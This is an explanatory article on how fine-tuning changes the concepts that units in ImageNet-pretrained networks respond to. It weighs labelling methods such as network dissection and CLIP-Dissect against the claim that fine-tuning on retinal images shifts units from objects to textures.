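# How fine-tuning changes the concepts in ImageNet-pretrained networks, and whether it favours textures over objects

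## Pretraining, fine-tuning and the units of an image network

An image network is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture as input and outputs information about it, usually a probability for each class on a fixed list. Developers usually start with a network already trained on a large general collection of photographs, most often ImageNet, and continue training it on a smaller collection for the job at hand, such as images of bird species or X-rays. The first stage is called pretraining, and its task is the source task. The second is called fine-tuning, and its task is the target task.

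Many components inside a pretrained network respond to things a person can name, such as dogs, wheels, stripes or the colour green. Fine-tuning changes the numbers that produce these responses, so it may also change what the components respond to. In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) tracked these responses in a network pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned to grade photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They reported that responses to objects gave way to responses to textures, and concluded that the network had learned to rely on texture.

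### ImageNet

ImageNet appeared in 2009 with over 3 million labelled images, when the usual datasets held tens of thousands, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). Its makers organised the images using WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy of meanings. By August 2014, ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Paid online workers checked whether each candidate image matched its category, and a later audit found 99.7% of the labels correct.

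The organisers of a yearly competition chose a fixed subset of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images. "Pretrained on ImageNet" usually means trained on this subset, though some networks were trained on the full collection. Each image has one label, nearly always a noun for an object, an animal or a place. A network therefore learns anything it encodes about stripes or colours while learning to predict these labels. Dog breeds make up 120 of the 1,000 classes, which probably helps to explain why descriptions of these networks mention dog detectors so often.

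### What the network computes

A convolutional network processes an image in a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of adjustable numbers called weights. The network slides each filter across the image. At every position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds the products, and replaces any negative sum with zero. This produces a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Many layers then shrink the map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

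*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes an eight-layer network. The first layer applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels and produces 96 maps of 55 by 55 values. The next layer applies its filters to those maps, so it can combine small patterns into larger ones. The final layers turn the last maps into class probabilities.

In a convolutional network, a unit is a channel, which consists of one filter and its map. The values in the map are the unit's activations. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, write these activations as a function of image and position, because a unit produces a grid of values for each image. To get a single number per image, researchers take the maximum or the average of the grid.

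*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels. At that size, a 224-by-224-pixel image makes 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers in the base-sized model) and uses no sliding filters after this step. It adds a second vector to each patch's vector to mark the patch's position, and includes one extra vector, the class token, in the sequence. The class token ends up holding a summary of the image, which the network uses to classify it.

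The sequence then passes through 12 blocks, each with two steps. In the self-attention step, every patch gets a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector. The network compares the query of one patch with the keys of all the others and computes weights as softmax(q·k / √d), where d is the length of the key vector and softmax makes the weights sum to one. It then gives the patch the sum of the values, multiplied by these weights. In the second step, a small two-layer network called an MLP processes each patch separately. Each step adds its output to its input. A unit here is one neuron of a layer, for example one of the 768 outputs of a block's MLP, tracked across all the patches.

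A unit in the first layer of a convolutional network depends on a few neighbouring pixels, whereas self-attention can mix information from the whole image in the first block. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some of the attention in that block did span the image while the rest stayed local, and that the average attention distance grew with depth.

Both designs learn in the same way. A loss function measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct label, and gradient descent shifts the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss.

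### Which weights move

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) splits a network into two parts, written f(x) = v · g(x; B). The function g, with weights B, turns an image x into a list of features. The head v is a final linear layer that weights the features and adds them up. Pretraining supplies a starting value B₀. The old head must be replaced because the new task has different classes. An ImageNet network has 1,000 outputs, for example, but grading retinopathy on a five-grade scale needs only five. Training regimes differ in whether and how B then changes.

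| Regime | Starting point | Weights that move | Can units below the head change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | B₀ and a new head | The head only | No |
| Partial fine-tuning | B₀ and a new head | The head and a chosen set of layers, usually the last few | Only from the first trained layer upwards |
| Full fine-tuning | B₀ and a new head | All | Yes, in every layer |
| Training from scratch | Random weights | All | There are no pretrained units to change |

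Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models*, trained an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer to detect diabetic retinopathy. Full fine-tuning adjusted 21.67 million weights, while a linear probe adjusted only 385, one for each of 384 features plus an offset. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so random guessing scores 0.5. On held-out images from the training collection, the probe reached 0.692 and full fine-tuning 0.740. On 366 images from APTOS, the retinal collection that Khan and colleagues also used, the scores were 0.791 and 0.920. ImageNet features evidently carry some information about retinal disease before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning them adds more.

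How much full fine-tuning improves on a linear probe depends on the task and the network. In an experiment on lung nodules in *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a linear probe scored 0.595, not far above guessing, while full fine-tuning scored 0.900. Fine-tuning a small part of the network can close much of this kind of gap. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), training only the last transformer block along with the head raised accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%.

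Full fine-tuning and training from scratch minimise the same loss over the same weights and, as Kumar and colleagues point out, differ only in where they start. The starting point still matters a good deal, and its effect can last through long training on the target task. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on five-grade retinopathy, with 143,669 images and 100 passes through the training data. Pretrained models averaged 67.1% accuracy and models trained from scratch 48.7%. Those averages cover different sets of architectures, and the pretrained group includes models that had already trained on retinal images, so the like-for-like pairs are better evidence. A base-sized vision transformer reached 65.8% from ImageNet weights and 41.8% from random ones, while SwinV2-tiny, a compact transformer, reached 69.6%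 and 55.6%.

The regime also limits what a study of units can find. Khan and colleagues must have changed at least some of the pretrained layers in their network, a 34-layer convolutional model called ResNet-34, because they report units changing from one pass through the data to the next. A linear probe would have kept those layers frozen, although their description of the network as a "feature extractor" with a linear layer on top would fit one.

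### From colours to objects

Zeiler and Fergus gave the classic account of what the layers of an ImageNet network respond to. They projected the strongest activations of selected units back to pixels to show which part of the image had caused them. Units in layer 2 responded to corners and to edges combined with colours. Units in layer 3 responded to textures such as mesh, and also to printed text. Layer 4 units were more specific to classes, responding to features such as dog faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 had units for whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses.

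That work relied on inspection by eye, whereas Bau and colleagues counted the concepts that units matched. In VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, the units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 kinds of object part, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier the numbers were 28, 25, 9 and 8, so the variety of parts peaked before the variety of objects. The network had trained on 365 types of scene and had never received a label for an object, yet one unit could separate aeroplanes from other ImageNet classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

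*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) found that vision transformers follow the same order, even though attention gives them the whole image from the start. Across four transformers with different kinds of pretraining, colours were the main category in the first block and had almost vanished by the last. Textures and materials were prominent in the early and middle blocks, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. A ResNet-50 showed much the same trend. Early units also shared labels more often. In the first block of one transformer, 19 units were labelled "green", whereas a late label usually occurred once or twice.

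The progression is a shift in proportions, and textures never disappear from the late layers. One of the layer 5 units that Zeiler and Fergus examined responded to the grass behind the objects. Many units also can't be described by a simple word. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only labels that scored above their layer's average, which left roughly 310 to 330 of the 768 units in each block, so their account covers less than half of the units. Counts of object and texture units before and after fine-tuning mean little unless they come from the same layer, because a slightly earlier layer would have more texture units even without fine-tuning.

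### Three questions about one retinal network

The claim that fine-tuning favours textures over objects can mean three different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- **Labels.** Do individual units change from object concepts to texture concepts? Researchers show the network a probing set, usually of natural images, give each unit the word that best fits its responses, and compare the labels before and after.
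- **Geometry.** Does a layer arrange images differently? With one coordinate per unit, every image becomes a point, and the question is whether the distances between the points have changed. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for an unchanged arrangement.
- **Behaviour.** Does the accuracy of the model come to depend more on texture? Answering this means removing or altering texture and watching what happens to the answers.

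The retinal network shows how the answers can differ. A retinal photograph contains a bright optic disc and branching vessels, and in a diseased eye also small dots called microaneurysms, patches of bleeding, and fatty deposits called exudates. Suppose a developer trains only a linear probe on such photographs. The units below the head don't change, so their labels and the geometry of every layer stay the same. But the new head may rely heavily on a "dotted" unit that the old ImageNet head hardly used, which would make the model's output depend more on dots.

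Labels can also change while the geometry stays the same. Suppose one unit responds to dogs with activation a and another to dots with activation b. If training replaced these activations with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, both units might need new labels, but the distance between any two images would not change, because the replacement amounts to a rotation of the axes. Real fine-tuning is unlikely to produce an exact rotation. Still, the way a layer divides its information among units affects a count of labels but not a measure of geometry such as CKA.

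The reverse can also happen. A network trained on dogs and cars probably represents all retinal photographs similarly, and fine-tuning may separate them by severity while each unit still responds most strongly to the same natural images. Kumar and colleagues prove a version of this for a two-layer linear network, where training changes the features along directions in which the training images vary but not along directions orthogonal to those. The proof does not directly apply to deep networks, which are not linear, but it gives a reason to expect different results from probing with retinal photographs and with natural images.

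A unit's label doesn't show how much the network's output depends on that unit, and this matters most for the retinal claim. Zeiler and Fergus covered up parts of a photograph of a car and found that the strongest unit in layer 5 responded to the lettering, while the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel. Bau and colleagues switched off units in the last convolutional layer of their scene network. When they left only 20 of the 512 units on, its accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell only from 81.4% to 77.7%. A tally of labels counts all 512 units equally. If half the units in the retinal network changed from "dog" to "dotted", its grades might still depend on the other half.

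Heatmaps, which colour the regions of an image that contributed most to a network's answer, may not be a reliable shortcut to understanding its behaviour. Verma and colleagues compared heatmaps with lesions that experts had outlined on 49 retinal photographs. With Grad-CAM, the most common method, the hottest point fell on a lesion in only 12% of the photographs. They add that even close agreement between a heatmap and the outlines would not show that the lesion caused the answer.

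Khan and colleagues labelled the network's units using Broden, a set of natural images annotated with objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. They inferred from the labels that the network relied on texture, but they report no test of whether altering a retinal photograph changed the grade.

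## How a unit is given a concept label

Khan and colleagues counted concept labels, so their finding can't be more reliable than the procedure that assigns the labels. Of the two most relevant procedures, network dissection compares where in an image a unit responds with where people have marked a concept. The other, CLIP-Dissect, ranks whole images by the unit's response and looks for a word that fits the highest-ranked ones.

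### Network dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method together with Broden, the image set used to probe units. Broden combines five older image collections and has 1,197 labels, each an English word with at least 10 example images. Annotators outlined most objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel, whereas a texture or scene label applies to a whole image. Software gave every pixel one of 11 colour names.

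To label a unit in a convolutional network, a researcher takes five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's map of activations.
2. Find the value that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. This is the unit's threshold.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotated image, filling in the new pixels by interpolation, and mark every pixel that reaches the threshold. The marked pixels form the unit's mask.
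4. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the unit's mask and the concept's mask, and divide by the number that lie in at least one of them. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU). The counts run over the whole set of images, not one image at a time.
5. Take the concept with the highest IoU and accept it as the unit's label if the score is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit's mask has 1,000 pixels, the mask for "dog" has 4,000, and they share 300. Their union is 1,000 + 4,000 − 300 = 4,700 pixels, so the IoU is 300/4,700, or about 0.064. This is above the threshold, so the unit counts as a dog detector unless another concept scores higher, even though 700 of its 1,000 pixels lie outside any dog. With masks of these sizes, the smallest overlap that passes is 193 pixels.

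Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that the low IoU cutoff of 0.04 was never justified, and that even the best examples published with the method reach only about 0.3. These low scores are partly explained by the activation threshold, which keeps a unit's mask small. The unit in the example could score no more than 1,000/4,000, or 0.25, even if it responded only to dogs. If its 1,000 pixels are 0.5% of the probing set, a mask placed at random would share about 20 pixels with "dog" and score 0.004. A score of 0.04 is a loose standard for a dog detector, but it is about ten times the score expected by chance for a single concept.

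Low scores are also normal for this task. In a later version of the method, Bau and colleagues replaced the human annotations with a segmentation model, a network trained to outline things in images, which itself averaged an IoU of only 23.4% on objects. Their aeroplane unit had an IoU of only 9.0%, despite its accuracy on ImageNet. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports that moving the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The stable ranking supports comparisons between whole networks, but is less help in deciding whether one unit near the threshold really changed its concept.

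Two details of the scoring affect comparisons between objects and textures. The pixel counts for a concept include only images that have some label of the same category, and Broden's texture labels all come from one collection of texture photographs. A unit that responds to both dogs and dots therefore keeps a higher score on "dotted", because its responses to dogs in the other collections aren't counted. But a texture's mask fills the whole image, so a unit that responds only to scattered dots covers little of the mask and scores lower. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

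Zhou and colleagues also asked online workers whether each unit's label described the image patches that activated it most. The units came from AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers, trained to recognise scenes. The last column below gives the share of fifth-layer labels that the workers accepted.

| Category | Labels in Broden | Average images per label | Units judged | Labels accepted |
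|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | 21 | 86% |
| Object | 584 | 491 | 114 | 75% |
| Part | 234 | 854 | 16 | 75% |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | 8 | 75% |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | 23 | 39% |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | 12 | 67% |

Texture labels did worst by a wide margin, although 23 units is a small sample. When people wrote descriptions for the same texture units, other workers accepted 96% of them, so the units had describable content that the automatic labels often missed. A finding that texture labels increase after fine-tuning therefore depends on the least reliable kind of label.

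### CLIP-Dissect

Network dissection can find only concepts that somebody has annotated. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed this restriction using CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts. CLIP turns an image or a text into a vector, and its training brings the vectors of matching pairs close together. The method needs no annotations and works with any images and any list of words, usually the 20,000 most common in English.

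The researcher first builds a matrix with one row per image and one column per word. Each entry is the inner product of the image and word vectors, which is high when the word suits the image according to CLIP. Dorszewski and colleagues used the ImageNet validation images and Broden together, so their matrix had 113,305 rows. The researcher then records the unit's average activation on each image and labels the unit with the word whose column best fits those activations.

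A plain comparison of the two lists of numbers works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely excite the unit. Oikarinen and Weng use a score called soft-WPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information) instead. For a word t and a unit k it is

score(t, k) = Σₓ log[1 + p(x ∈ Bₖ) · (p(t|x) − 1)] − λ log p(t)

Bₖ is the set of images that represent the unit's concept. Membership is uncertain, so each image x gets a probability of belonging to the set, which falls from 0.998 for the image that excites the unit most to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all the others. The term p(t|x) is the probability CLIP assigns to the word for that image. An image adds log 1, or zero, to the word's score if the word fits it perfectly. If the word doesn't fit at all, the image adds about −6.2 if it ranks first and −3.5 if it ranks hundredth, so a mismatch near the top lowers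 the score more, but no single image can rule out a word. The final term, with λ set to 1, penalises words that suit the images of most units in the layer.

A unit's label depends on only 100 images out of more than 100,000, so fine-tuning can change the label while the unit's response to nearly all the other images stays the same. The label also depends on the rest of the layer. If many other units start to respond to dotted images, p("dotted") goes up, and a unit whose own activations have not changed could lose the label "dotted".

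The method gives every unit its best-matching word, even if the match is poor, so it needs a cutoff. Two evaluators judged whether labels fitted the 10 images that activated each unit most, and their ratings averaged 0.655 on a scale from 0 to 1. Oikarinen and Weng set the cutoff at a soft-WPMI of 0.16 because labels above it had an average rating of 0.75. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, 77.8% of units scored above the cutoff. Dorszewski and colleagues point out that the scores depend on the word list and the probing images, so they used each layer's mean score as the cutoff. This makes layers comparable, but if fine-tuning made every label in a layer worse, the mean would fall too, and about as many units would still score above it.

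CLIP-Dissect can be tested directly on a classifier's final layer, where each unit stands for a known class. With the 1,000 ImageNet class names as its word list, it named 95% of the units correctly. Its mistakes in hidden layers matter more for textures. Oikarinen and Weng report that it labelled one early unit "zebra" though the unit probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" though that unit probably detects blue. Network dissection also confuses objects with patterns. It labelled one AlexNet unit "chequered" when people described it as detecting windows, and another "crosswalk" when people described it as detecting horizontal lines. Some apparent changes from object to texture, or back, may therefore be changes in the label rather than in what the unit detects.

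### Judging a unit by its favourite images

Researchers often check a label by looking at the images in the probing set that activate the unit most. Activation maximisation instead creates an image that strongly activates the unit. It starts from an initial image, computes how each pixel affects the unit's activation, adjusts the pixels to increase that activation, and repeats. The method uses gradients as ordinary training does, but it changes the pixels and keeps the network's weights fixed.

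The results can be striking, but they are hard to interpret. Freiesleben discusses one unit for which different starting points and objectives produced cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. The pictures look unnatural, and viewers tend to see familiar things in ambiguous shapes. A newer approach searches over descriptions instead of pixels. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. The language model uses the scores to make its next proposal, and the process runs for ten rounds. For one unit, the search began with suggestions such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and arrived at "weightlifting".

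The images that activate a unit most strongly, real or synthetic, show only the top of its activation range. When Oikarinen and Weng sampled more of that range, their labels fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but images from the top 1% and 5% were often only loosely related to the label. Colour labels fitted these lower-ranked images better than labels for complex concepts did.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show how labelling a unit only from the pictures that activate it can mislead. They use six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a unit responds only to the three pets. A rater who sees only those pictures has no reason to prefer "pet" to "animal", since both words fit. IoU gives "pet" a score of 1 and "animal" 0.5, because it also counts the three animals the unit does not respond to.

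They then tested 18 measures of label quality by randomly removing half of a concept's labels, or adding as many wrong ones, and checking whether the score fell. Only five measures passed both tests, including IoU and the correlation between a unit's activations and the presence of the concept. Ratings of top images failed completely when labels became too broad. These results support network dissection's use of IoU, but not its choice of threshold or vocabulary.

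### Rotating the units

All these methods assume that a single unit is the right thing to label. But a layer's units can also be combined into countless weighted mixtures, and earlier work found random mixtures as easy to interpret as single units. If that were generally true, "the concept of a unit" would mean very little, because any mixture would have a concept too.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested this on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They multiplied its 256 activations by a random rotation matrix, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones, and ran network dissection again. The number of unique detectors (different concepts that at least one unit matched) fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Training had evidently aligned some concepts with individual units rather than with random mixtures of them.

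A rotation destroys no information, since the next layer could undo it by multiplying by the inverse matrix. Zhou and colleagues checked that a network can learn to cope with rotation by freezing the convolutional layers of another AlexNet and retraining the layers above from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with rotated ones, so the alignment between units and concepts, though real, isn't necessary for the network to classify images.

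A fall in object labels after fine-tuning could therefore mean that the network lost information about objects, or that it spread the same information over more units. We can't tell which from the labels alone, but CKA can help because rotating the activations doesn't change its value.

Training settings can also change the detector counts, even when the task stays the same. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, and found more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Accuracy was 49.2%, against about 50.0% with dropout. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, cut the number of detectors substantially while accuracy rose slightly to 50.5%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its units more easily. A shift towards textures can therefore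 be attributed to a new task only after ruling out causes like these.

### Several meanings and missing words

Many units respond to more than one concept, but network dissection labels each unit with only its best match. A unit with an IoU of 0.06 for "dog" and 0.05 for "dotted" therefore counts as an object unit. A slight fall in the first score or rise in the second would make it count as a texture unit, even though the unit had barely changed.

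Describing a unit with several concepts can match its activations better than using just one. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared labelling methods on late layers of two ImageNet networks. One method describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. Its descriptions of ResNet-50 units had an average correlation of 0.18 with the real activations when it used one concept per unit, drawn from class labels, and 0.29 when it used an average of 4.4 concepts per unit.

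They also paid online workers to mark which images contained a concept, choosing the images to estimate how well the concept fit a unit over its whole range of activation. The five methods in this part of the study produced single descriptions with average correlations of only 0.12 to 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match. CLIP-Dissect came second with 0.16, ahead of two methods built on large language models. Some of the shortfall is noise, since the workers made errors on about 13% of their judgements. But a one-word label, even a good one, seems to predict little of what a unit does across all images.

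Network Dissection was not shortlisted for that part. In an automated comparison on ResNet-50, it scored 0.12, against 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect. This is probably because its labelled dataset, Broden, lacks many of the animal species that late ImageNet units respond to, and the method can only assign labels from that dataset. Bau, Zhou and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2017. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues note that Broden may suit early layers and scene networks better.

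An open word list reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The search by Zaigrajew and colleagues started from the 1,000 ImageNet class names, and for 25% of units it found a better label outside them. Their labels scored 0.95, against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, on a benchmark that generates pictures of each label and estimates how often the unit responds more strongly to them than to control images. This comparison somewhat favours their method, because the benchmark used the same image generator. The method still ranked first overall on a correlation test without generated images.

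Tests with generated pictures have become common. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes another, which scores a label from 0 to 1 by how strongly the unit responds to pictures of it, compared with pictures of every other label. Such tests tend to give high scores to labels that are too narrow. If a unit responds to all cats, pictures of black cats will activate it just as strongly, so "black cat" will score as highly as "cat".

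### Whether a labelled unit does anything

According to Freiesleben, a unit represents a concept only if it responds to the concept and if removing the unit stops the concept from influencing the network's answers. A label is evidence only that the unit responds to the concept. He cites an earlier study in which removing a unit had little effect on overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on the affected classes by about 8% on average, and concludes that networks probably don't store human concepts in single units.

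The best reply comes from the other half of Bau and colleagues' ski-resort experiment, in which they ranked units by their importance to a given class and forced the most important to output zero. Without the top four, accuracy on ski resorts fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the top 20, it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% of random guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scene types hardly changed (53.3% to 52.6%). Other classes showed the same pattern, with accuracy averaging 53.0% without their top 20 units. The top four units for ski resorts also had sensible labels: snow, mountains, houses and trees.

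This experiment is strong evidence that small groups of units matter. It also helps to explain the weak effects Freiesleben cites, since overall accuracy can change little even when accuracy on one class collapses. It doesn't quite meet his second condition, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by their effect on accuracy and looked at the labels afterwards. The experiment therefore doesn't show that removing every "snow" unit would stop the network from using the concept of snow.

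They did choose units by label in a different kind of network, one that generates pictures of churches. Switching off the 20 units that best matched "tree" removed 53.3% of the tree pixels and left the buildings intact. Zaigrajew and colleagues studied classifiers and edited the input instead. When they erased a volcano or a steam train from a photograph, the unit with that label almost stopped responding. This confirms what activates the unit, but doesn't show how the unit affects the network's classification.

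### Medical networks and everyday photographs

Khan and colleagues used Broden's everyday scenes to probe a network fine-tuned on retinal photographs. Dorszewski and colleagues used Broden and ImageNet photographs to probe networks fine-tuned on microscope images of blood cells. In both cases the probing images differ greatly from the fine-tuning images, which weakens the labels in several ways.

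Network dissection uses a relative threshold that selects the top 0.5% of a unit's activations on the probing set, however weak they are. For example, a unit might reach an activation of 10 on the fatty deposits in a diseased retina but never exceed 1 on Broden. Network dissection would still build a full mask from the unit's weak responses to furniture and fabric, and may well give it a texture label. CLIP-Dissect has the same weakness because it ranks images and ignores how strong the activations are.

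Changing the probing images can also change a network's labels, even if the network stays the same. In the final-layer test on ImageNet, CLIP-Dissect's accuracy dropped from 95.0% to 46.2% when Oikarinen and Weng replaced the ImageNet images with CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, even though the word list still included the correct names. Broden has no label for a microaneurysm, so a unit that learned to detect these small dots could at best get a word such as "dotted". The unit would then have a texture label even though it detects a particular medical object.

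Probing with medical images instead has its own limits. Oikarinen and Weng warn that their method works well only on images that CLIP handles well, and Zaigrajew and colleagues expect general language models and image generators to have similar trouble in medicine. One remedy is a specialised model. For networks that classify skin lesions, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) used skin images with WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP made for that field. But a vocabulary of lesions would be poorly suited to describing the dog and wheel units of the original ImageNet network, so a fair comparison before and after fine-tuning probably requires applying both kinds of probing set to both networks.

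## Whether a unit keeps its concept during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning has three possible outcomes for a unit. The unit may keep its concept and still respond to dogs, for example. It may adjust its concept, such as from the eyes of animals to the eyes of people. Or it may take on a new concept with no evident connection to the old one.

Category totals can't show whether individual units kept their concepts. If ten units change from "dog" to "dotted" while ten others change from "dotted" to "dog", the totals stay the same although twenty units have new concepts. Researchers therefore have to compare each unit's labels before and after fine-tuning. They can do this because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so channel 15 afterwards is a modified version of channel 15 before. Two networks trained from different random weights have no such correspondence between their channels.

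### From objects to scenes and back

The fullest count of this kind is from 2017 and covers AlexNet, a 2012 design. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places365, a set of photographs of 365 types of scene, and a Places-trained AlexNet on ImageNet. They used network dissection to label the 256 units of the last convolutional layer at several points during training.

When a network trained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on Places, 139 of its 256 units (54%) ended with the label they started with. In the other direction, 135 did (53%). The fine-tuned networks reached almost the same accuracy as networks trained from scratch, but in less time. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to feature reuse, meaning the network solves the target task with features it already had.

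They also sorted the 117 units whose concepts changed during fine-tuning on Places by what the old and new concepts had in common. The number of units that count as "adjusted" depends on how similar the two concepts must be, as the two right-hand columns show.

| Old and new concept | Units | Fate if any resemblance counts | Fate if only the kind of object counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label | 139 | Kept | Kept |
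| Similar kind of object | 13 | Adjusted | Adjusted |
| Similar shape | 47 | Adjusted | New |
| Similar texture | 31 | Adjusted | New |
| Similar colour | 18 | Adjusted | New |
| No clear resemblance | 8 | New | New |

The number of units with a new concept is therefore 8 if similar concepts count as the same, or 104 if they don't. Zhou and colleagues give no rule for judging similarity, and most pairs of concepts resemble each other in some way, so 8 is probably too low. The stricter count of 104 is the relevant one for checking whether the network still has its dog detectors.

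The "similar texture" row counts 31 units whose old and new concepts look alike in texture, but these units did not necessarily become texture detectors. Unit 15, for instance, detected white dogs before fine-tuning and waterfalls afterward. Two other dog units came to detect horses and cows, which makes sense for a network learning scenes such as pastures and corrals. In the network fine-tuned from Places to ImageNet, several units became dog detectors.

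A finding about the labelling threshold may explain why old and new concepts so often look alike. At network dissection's usual threshold of 0.5%, one unit matched "horse" and another matched "painting", but at a looser threshold both matched "brown" best. A unit can evidently respond to a colour in general but most strongly to one object of that colour. Fine-tuning might then change which brown object excites the unit most without changing its weaker response to brown in general.

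Zhou and colleagues also counted how many different object concepts the layer detected. During fine-tuning to Places, the count fell at first and then kept rising. During fine-tuning to ImageNet, it fell slowly throughout, even though ImageNet's classes are mostly objects. One likely reason is that the measure counts each concept once, however many units detect it. If five units that detected five kinds of furniture all become dog detectors, the layer has as many object units as before but four fewer object concepts. A fall in this count is therefore poor evidence of a shift to textures.

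The timing of the measurement also matters. Before unit 15 settled on waterfalls, its label changed to "white" and then to "crystalline", which is a texture in Broden. A researcher who stopped training at "crystalline" would have recorded a change from object to texture. That change would have seemed to confirm the trend if the layer's count of object concepts was still in its early dip. Unit 132, in the network being fine-tuned on ImageNet, changed more directly, going from "hair" to "dog" early on.

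### Pictures of units before and after

In *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020) studied units through pictures rather than one-word labels. They made the pictures by activation maximisation from InceptionV1, a convolutional network with 57 convolutional layers and 7,280 channels. InceptionV1 was already old in 2020, but its pictures are unusually easy to interpret.

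Starting from ImageNet weights, they fine-tuned every layer on one of three collections:

- CelebA, with more than 200,000 photographs of faces, each marked for 40 yes-or-no attributes
- Flowers17, with 1,360 photographs of 17 kinds of flower
- Animals, with 6,200 photographs of 31 breeds of cat and dog

How a channel changed depended a good deal on its depth. In the lowest layers, channels mostly kept their pattern and changed only the colours they responded to most strongly. Further up, the changes were subtle at first and then larger. Some middle-layer channels that had responded to parts of animal faces now responded to the corresponding parts of human faces, a clear case of an adjusted concept. Channels in the top convolutional layers of the CelebA network produced whole faces. The middle layers were the easiest to interpret in the original ImageNet network, but the top layers were the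 easiest in the fine-tuned networks.

To see how quickly this happened, Szabó and colleagues ran a separate experiment on CelebA with only 10 images per training step. Facial features appeared after 10 to 60 steps (100 to 600 images). ImageNet photographs also contain people, so the network might already have had these features. Szabó and colleagues think it mostly learned them during fine-tuning, because the pictures made beforehand rarely showed anything similar in the higher layers. That inference is reasonable but not secure, because activation maximisation shows what excites a channel most, and a channel could have responded weakly to faces before fine-tuning made that response the strongest.

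The pictures contain repeating patterns, and a channel tended to keep the size of its pattern through fine-tuning, even when the content changed. The distance between repeats ranges from 4 pixels to about 120 in an image 224 pixels wide. It is larger in deeper layers on average, but also varies within a layer. Like the resemblances in AlexNet, the persistence of pattern size suggests that a unit's old concept limits what its new one can be.

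On the two small collections, many of the higher channels ended up with indistinguishable pictures. Szabó and colleagues concede that the optimisation might have caused this, but they consider the effect too common and consistent for that explanation. If they are right, fine-tuning on a small collection can reduce the number of distinct concepts in a layer without favouring any category.

They also used a separate face-generating network to make photorealistic pictures for the top layer of the CelebA network. These pictures often shared distinctive features with the ordinary pictures of the same channels. But the generator can produce only faces, so the evidence that these channels prefer faces has to come from the ordinary pictures.

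The study has no counts. Szabó and colleagues acknowledge the "thin line between highlighting and cherry-picking" and published all their roughly 30,000 pictures so others could check. They also warn that people tend to invent stories about ambiguous images, and say that claims about networks need quantitative follow-up. Their observations about speed and pattern size would be fairly easy to test quantitatively.

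Neither experiment fits a general rule that fine-tuning replaces objects with textures. AlexNet had more object concepts after fine-tuning on Places, and faces filled the top layers of the network fine-tuned on CelebA. But the target images in all these cases were ordinary photographs of scenes, faces, flowers and pets. Retinal photographs contain no such objects, so a network fine-tuned on them could behave differently.

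### How often labels change without a new task

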